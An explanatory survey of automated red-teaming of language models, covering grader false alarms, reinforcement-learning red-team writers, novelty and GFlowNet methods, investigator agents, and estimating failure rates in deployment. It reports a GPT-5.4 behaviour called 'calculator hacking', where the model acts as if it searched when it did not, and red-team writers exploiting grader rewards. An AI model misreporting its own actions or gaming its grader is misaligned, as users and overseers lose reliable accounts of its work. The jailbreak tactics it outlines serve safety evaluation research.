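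*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clearer example from outside jailbreaking, in which a program was improving a prompt to raise a grader's marks. The grader gave too much weight to certain keywords. The program added an uninformative preamble full of those keywords to every answer, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

### Confirming hits with a second grader

A second grader that the search never uses can remove some false hits. Suppose half of the first grader's hits are false. If the second grader accepts 90% of the real hits and 10% of the false ones, only 10% of the remaining hits are false. If it instead accepts half of the false ones, 36% of the remaining hits are false.

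Studies disagree about which case is more realistic. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 confirmed 60 of 65 successes reported by Claude Haiku and graded another three as partial successes. This comparison had no human labels, so both graders could be wrong about the same replies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports less encouraging results. It tested four other graders on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, all flagged by StrongREJECT, and they were right less than 60% of the time on average. If such a grader correctly judged 57% of the harmful replies and 57% of the harmless ones, filtering the full set with it would raise the share of real hits from 22% to only 27%. Combining the graders didn't solve the problem, because for some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The four graders are much older than GPT-5.4, so a stronger one might do better. But *Sample,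 Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that when graders share blind spots, using more of them can make a wrong acceptance more likely.

Chouldechova and colleagues selected replies with one classifier and judged them with another. The success rate was only modestly lower than when the same classifier did both. Perhaps few replies were selected because of mistakes that only one classifier makes. The two classifiers may also make the same mistakes, since their developers trained them in the same way on similar data.

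If the tester resumes the search whenever the second grader rejects a hit, that grader becomes part of the stopping rule. The formula then applies again with a smaller f, and a long enough search on an unbreakable model will still end in a false alarm. Resuming can be worthwhile, but someone or something that played no part in the search then needs to check the final hits.

### Reading the hits and measuring f

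Human review is fairly practical because people only have to read the hits. Hughes and colleagues had at most 159 final hits to read per model, from as many as 1.59 million attempts. *REPRO* recommends checking a sample of its results with both human labels and a grader that the search didn't use.

People can be most certain that an attack succeeded when success has a visible effect. The reviewers for *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) checked logs to see whether attacks on AI agents had produced a specified result. They agreed with the two graders on 94% and 98% of the sampled cases, and in every disagreement the grader had reported a success that hadn't happened. Written replies are harder to judge, since it can take an expert to tell whether a model's instructions would work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead assessed whether the model was trying to comply. Reviewing only the replies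 that a grader marked as harmful also cannot reveal the harmful ones it missed.

Graders that rate usefulness are clearly better than those that look for refusals, as the comparisons by Souly and colleagues and by Mu show. A grader of the whole reply can also guide a search well, as the ECHO experiments showed. But human review is still needed with a usefulness score, as StrongREJECT's 78% false alarms show.

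*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply had an independent 22% chance of being a real success, ten would include at least one real success 92% of the time. But if the model always resists a request, all ten would be false positives, so someone still has to read them.

Continuing past the first hit also lets the tester measure f. The tester runs the search for a fixed number of attempts, has people read every flagged reply, and divides the number of false alarms by the number of attempts. Dividing the number of confirmed successes by the number of attempts gives p.

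Measuring f takes a large trial. If 3,000 attempts produce no false alarm, f could still be as high as 0.001, and at that rate a search of 10,000 attempts would produce ten false alarms on average. Showing that f is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000 attempts without a false alarm, although people would have to read only the flagged replies. The trial also has to use the same model and the same kind of search as the real one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* advises remeasuring a grader's errors whenever the model that produces the replies changes, and the jump from 6% to 43% when Llama 3 8B gained circuit breakers shows how large the change can be.

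## Red-team models trained on a classifier's confidence

Best-of-N and PAIR start from scratch with each harmful request. A developer can instead train a language model to write attacks, so that it improves with practice and can then produce as many as needed with little compute. This is called a red-team model, after the red teams of testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its reward during training is usually a grader's confidence that the target's replies are harmful. The grader can be wrong, as in any jailbreak search, but training adds another problem because the model learns to repeat whatever has earned a high reward.

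### How the questions became alike

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote opening questions, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability, r, that each reply was offensive.

At first, the writer had no special training. Given only the start of a list of questions to ask someone, it produced 500,000 of them, and the classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the writer on the questions that had worked, then trained it further with reinforcement learning to maximise

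(1 − α) × average reward − α × drift

The reward for a question is −log(1 − r), or −3 if the text has no question mark. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the writer's probabilities have moved from those it had before reinforcement learning. A lower α lets the writer drift further.

The table gives the share of offensive replies and two measures of variety. Overlap (Self-BLEU, from 0 to 100) is higher when the questions share more word sequences. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

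| Writer | Offensive replies | Overlap | Unique sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| no special training | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With α at 0.4, the writer roughly matched the human testers on both counts. With α at 0.3, it provoked three times as many offensive replies, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Most were about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Some barely made sense, such as "If you can be invisible and be invisible, would you be invincible?"

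The chatbot did have this weakness. It sometimes answered that it would spy on people, and the classifier flagged 46.3% of its replies that mentioned invisibility. But the red-team model had already generated such questions before reinforcement learning, so the training mainly made a known failure more frequent. The failure rate depends heavily on which model writes the questions. The same chatbot failed 3.7% of the time with one red-team model and 42.3% with another.

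The reward also differs from the failure rate, which counts a reply as offensive if r is at least 0.5. Ten replies rated 0.5 all count, and their average reward is 0.69. One reply rated 0.999 and nine rated zero have the same average reward, although only one counts. The logarithm thus favours replies that the classifier rates very close to 1, including any that it rates that high by mistake.

### Why maximising an average removes variety

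Suppose the writer can ask two types of question. Type A succeeds 40% of the time and type B 39%. If a share q of its questions are type A, the average success rate is

0.40q + 0.39(1 − q) = 0.39 + 0.01q

This is highest when q is 1, so the best writer never asks type B, however small the gap.

A drift penalty changes the best answer. If the writer maximises average success minus β times the drift, the best share for each type is proportional to

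(share before training) × exp(success rate / β)

If both types were equally common before training and β is 0.01, the ratio of A to B after training is exp(0.01/0.01), or 2.72, so the writer asks type A 73% of the time and type B 27%. An entropy term, which rewards randomness directly, gives the same result here. In general, an entropy term pushes the writer towards producing all texts equally often, whereas a drift penalty pushes it towards producing each text as often as it did before training. If the writer had asked type A ten times as often as type B before training, the drift penalty would leave it asking type A 96% of the time.

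A penalty that preserves more types also preserves more useless questions. Suppose types A and B each made up 1% of questions before training, and so did a third type, C, which succeeds 20% of the time. The other 97% were ordinary questions that succeed 4% of the time.

| Penalty strength β | Type A | Type B | Type C | Ordinary | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 19% | 3% | 57% | 19% |
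| 0.03 | 58% | 42% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% | almost none | almost none | 40% |

With β at 0.03, the writer keeps a good balance between types A and B but writes almost no type C questions, even though a question that works one time in five reveals a serious failure. Keeping type C at even 3% means that more than half of all questions are ordinary ones.

Perfect training would reach these shares, but in practice the writer learns only from questions it has tried. If it settles on type A before it has ever asked a type B question, the reward contains no evidence that type B exists.

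### Rewarding novelty

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added a reward for questions unlike those the red-team model had asked before. One term penalises word sequences shared with earlier questions, and another penalises similar meaning, as measured by a model that turns sentences into vectors. They also added an entropy term.

Unlike the drift penalty, the novelty bonus for a type shrinks as the writer uses that type. Once the bonus for type A has fallen 0.01 below the bonus for type B, type B earns a higher reward, and the writer switches to it until its bonus has fallen too.

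Hong and colleagues trained a prompt-writing model with 137 million parameters against several small models, running each method three times. On a task of continuing film reviews, the novelty rewards made the prompts more varied and provoked about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning. Against two instruction-following models, the novelty rewards increased both variety and toxicity. Changing the drift penalty did not produce equal gains. The entropy term alone slightly increased variety in meaning but did not change the overlap in wording.

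The method also found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama 2, a model with extensive safety training. The paper's main text prints four of them, and they suggest that the writer exploited the classifier:

| Subject of the question | Gist of Llama 2's reply | Rated probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| being a doctor | the user is a language model and cannot become one | 94% |
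| the life of a Chinese cook | the question makes no sense | 88% |
| what a child can do for a parent | children cannot support anyone | 85% |
| playing college football | it is not a real activity | 51% |

These replies are wrong and rather rude, but few people would call them toxic. Hong and colleagues chose the examples, perhaps because they were mild enough to publish, so the other 192 may be worse. If the others are similar, the search found a weakness in the classifier more than in Llama 2.

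The examples also show that varied questions don't always expose varied failures. The four questions have little in common, so they would earn a high novelty reward. But in all four replies, Llama 2 thanks the user and then says it must "point out" that something is wrong with the question, which is at most one kind of failure. The driving searches had a similar problem when they rewarded differences in the shape of a path rather than in the cause of a crash.

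An earlier method instead rewarded variety in the target's replies. Hong and colleagues found that this produced less varied questions, because a red-team model can get varied replies by reusing old questions. However, their comparison measured variety among the questions, which favours a method trained to increase it.

### Giving the writer a different goal each time

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, developed at OpenAI, that assigns the writer a failure to seek instead of letting it choose. A language model first produces a long list of goals, each with its own test. For the goal of persuading the user to exercise, the test is whether the reply urges daily exercise. The writer then receives one goal at a time, and its reward is the probability, according to a grader,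 that the reply passes that goal's test.

If types A and B are separate goals, the writer can no longer abandon type B, because a type A success is not rewarded when the goal is B. The variety is then in kinds of failure, at least as far as the list distinguishes them. But the writer looks only for failures on the list.

The writer can still use one trick for every goal. Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacks were varied by the usual measures but relied on a few tactics. They therefore let the writer make several attempts in a row, showed it the earlier ones, and rewarded it for succeeding in a new way. Their similarity measure focuses on style and tactics rather than subject matter. They report that the resulting attacks were highly effective and considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods.

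How well the method enforces the goals depends on how it combines its rewards. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, the main reward is the goal's own test. For unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues average that test with the score of a general moderation model. A reply that the moderation model scores as certainly unsafe but that fails the goal's test gets 0.5, so the writer could get half the reward on every goal by provoking the same unsafe reply. Multiplying the two scores would prevent this but give the writer less guidance early in training, when it rarely meets both conditions.

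### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) argues that existing methods still collapse to a few attacks or produce weak ones, even when they reward novelty. Its method trains the writer, a generative flow network (GFlowNet), to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward instead of searching for the best text. Types A and B would then get 50.6% and 49.4%. A second phase of training smooths the result. The attacks worked on a wide range of models, and target models trained to resist them also resisted attacks from other reinforcement-learning methods. This is some evidence that the attacks covered more than one weakness.

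Proportional sampling has its own problem with ordinary questions. A thousand of them with a reward of 0.04 each add up to 40, while one question of type A and one of type B add up to 0.79, so the writer would ask A or B only 2% of the time. Raising every reward to the tenth power before sampling solves this. A and B then get 56% and 44%, but type C nearly vanishes along with the ordinary questions. Training with an entropy term would produce exactly the same shares if the reward were the logarithm of the success rate, so any advantage of flow networks over that kind of training must come from how well they reach those shares.

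The red-team model also samples texts, not kinds of failure. If type A can be worded in 100 ways and type B in 10, and the model is equally likely to produce each wording, it produces type A 91% of the time.

Each group of researchers has criticized the others' methods. *DiveR-CT* (2024) argues that sampling in proportion to reward gives the writer no reason to look for kinds of attack it hasn't yet found. It also reports that novelty rewards based on past attempts encourage variety at first but become less effective as training goes on. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) say that flow networks are prone to unstable training and collapse, and that noisy rewards from graders speed up the collapse.

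Part of the instability comes from estimating Z, the total reward of all possible texts, which the method needs to turn rewards into probabilities. Kwon and colleagues avoid Z by comparing texts in pairs. If one text has a reward of 0.40 and another 0.39, the writer should produce them in the ratio 40 to 39, whatever Z is. They also filter out comparisons that noise could distort, and add a term that keeps the writer from getting stuck on gibberish.

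### Investigator models

More recently, researchers have trained models to bring about whatever behaviour the tester describes. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call such a model an investigator in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Their investigator receives a piece of text and must write a prompt that makes the target model produce it. It learns from pairs of its own prompts to prefer the one that makes the text more likely.

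The investigator collapsed here too, and in some runs it learned mainly to tell the target to repeat the text, which works but reveals little. Li and colleagues then trained more investigators in rounds, penalizing each one for prompts the earlier ones would have written, and combined them all. They tested the method on 50 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 25 attempts per request. Entropy here measures how widely the investigator spreads its probability over different wordings.

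| Investigator | Success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 42% | 0.333 |
| round 1 | 98% | 0.299 |
| round 2 | 88% | 0.287 |
| round 3 | 80% | 0.394 |
| round 4 | 86% | 0.551 |
| all rounds combined | 98% | 2.079 |

Each investigator still produced a narrow range of attacks, and most of the variety came from combining investigators. The entropy may overstate the number of tactics. In the published examples, the prompts from rounds 1 and 2 both ask the target to play a villain, and those from rounds 3 and 4 both ask for a very short example of the forbidden text.

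For harmful requests, Li and colleagues rewarded the investigator according to the likelihood of an agreeable opening, the same measure that GCG uses. They expected the investigator to exploit this reward, so they added a language model that checks whether the reply is actually harmful. The prompt in the round 4 example still requests a single sentence containing the agreeable opening, which would raise the likelihood while leaving little room for harmful content. Li and colleagues also warn that the GPT-4 grader used to measure the success rates gives some false positives.

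The attacks transferred to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 26% of the requests and to GPT-4o on up to 28%. Li and colleagues then replaced the real user conversations in the investigator's early training with synthetic ones. Success on Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 100%, but it fell to zero on Claude and to at most 8% on GPT-4o. The real conversations may have included jailbreaks written by people, in which case much of the transfer came from those jailbreaks and not from the reward.

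Rare behaviours are harder to train on, because an investigator that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a remedy developed at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. A separate model proposes replies that show the behaviour, and these are used to calculate a lower bound on the target's tendency to behave that way, which gives the investigator a smoother reward. The bound can be too low but not too high, so a high value can mislead only if the judge of the behaviour is wrong. The recipe for robustness also errs in only one direction, since it never overstates the distance to failure.

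The targets included Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, according to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's careers page, *3b1b Talent*. The investigators found that some models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Schwettmann describes one such prompt that reads like a message from an anxious, depressed person. A failure like this matters even if it is rare, and a reader can confirm it without trusting the reward.

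### How often users would meet these behaviours

The failure rate in use is a sum over all possible inputs:

Σ (how often users write the input) × (chance that the model fails on it)

Training a red-team model against a classifier favors questions that the target model is likely to fail on, but ignores how often users ask them. If users ask a question in one of every million conversations and the model fails on it 40% of the time, the question causes 0.4 failures per million conversations. A question that comes up in 1% of conversations and fails one time in a thousand causes 10 per million, but the reward would rank it far lower.

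In principle, a tester with a model of what users write could correct for this with importance sampling, since the red-team model can compute the probability of any text it writes. But a collapsed red-team model hardly ever produces most kinds of input. In the earlier example with β at 0.01, fewer than one question in a trillion would be ordinary, so no practical sample could show how the target handles ordinary questions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general criticism of automated red teaming, that it shows where a model fails but not how probable that region of inputs is.

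Schwettmann acknowledges that the investigators' results do not show how likely the situations are in the real world. The same caution applies to tests on generated scenarios, such as those Anthropic ran with its tool Bloom to compare 16 frontier models on four behaviours, including sabotage and delusional sycophancy. Bloom's elicitation rate is the share of generated test runs in which the behaviour scored at least 7 out of 10. It is useful for comparing models but does not measure how often users encounter the behaviour.

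Making each prompt more realistic may not make an audit much more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* trained models to write prompts that were harder to tell from real ones, then gave them to Petri, an automated auditing agent. The complete conversations were as easy to tell from real use as before, because the scenarios were harmful and the exchanges had an unnatural structure.

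A developer with access to real conversations can measure the rate more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

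For comparison, Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's collection of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. These come from users rather than a trained red-team model, but they too were chosen because they cause failures. In categories where the real rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time in the same categories. Its predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Assuming no change was also hard to beat, because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories.

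The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Calculator hacking was also the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period, and an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. A red-team model rewarded for offensive or dangerous replies would have had no incentive to look for it, because a harm classifier would probably never reward this behaviour.

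Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce a given behaviour and use the highest values to forecast what would happen with many more queries than they tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that, at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm produces an average of one harmful reply a day. It uses importance sampling, drawing replies from a deliberately unsafe model, to estimate the probability of harm for a particular input. A tester still has to know how often users write that input.

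Eshra and colleagues apply a form of multilevel splitting to the prompts themselves, which they make by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. They could estimate the probability of extremely long replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied widely with the model used to turn the numbers into tokens, and the researchers say they are not the rates to expect in real use. The estimates allow a fair comparison between models on the same random prompts, but few users write anything like those prompts.
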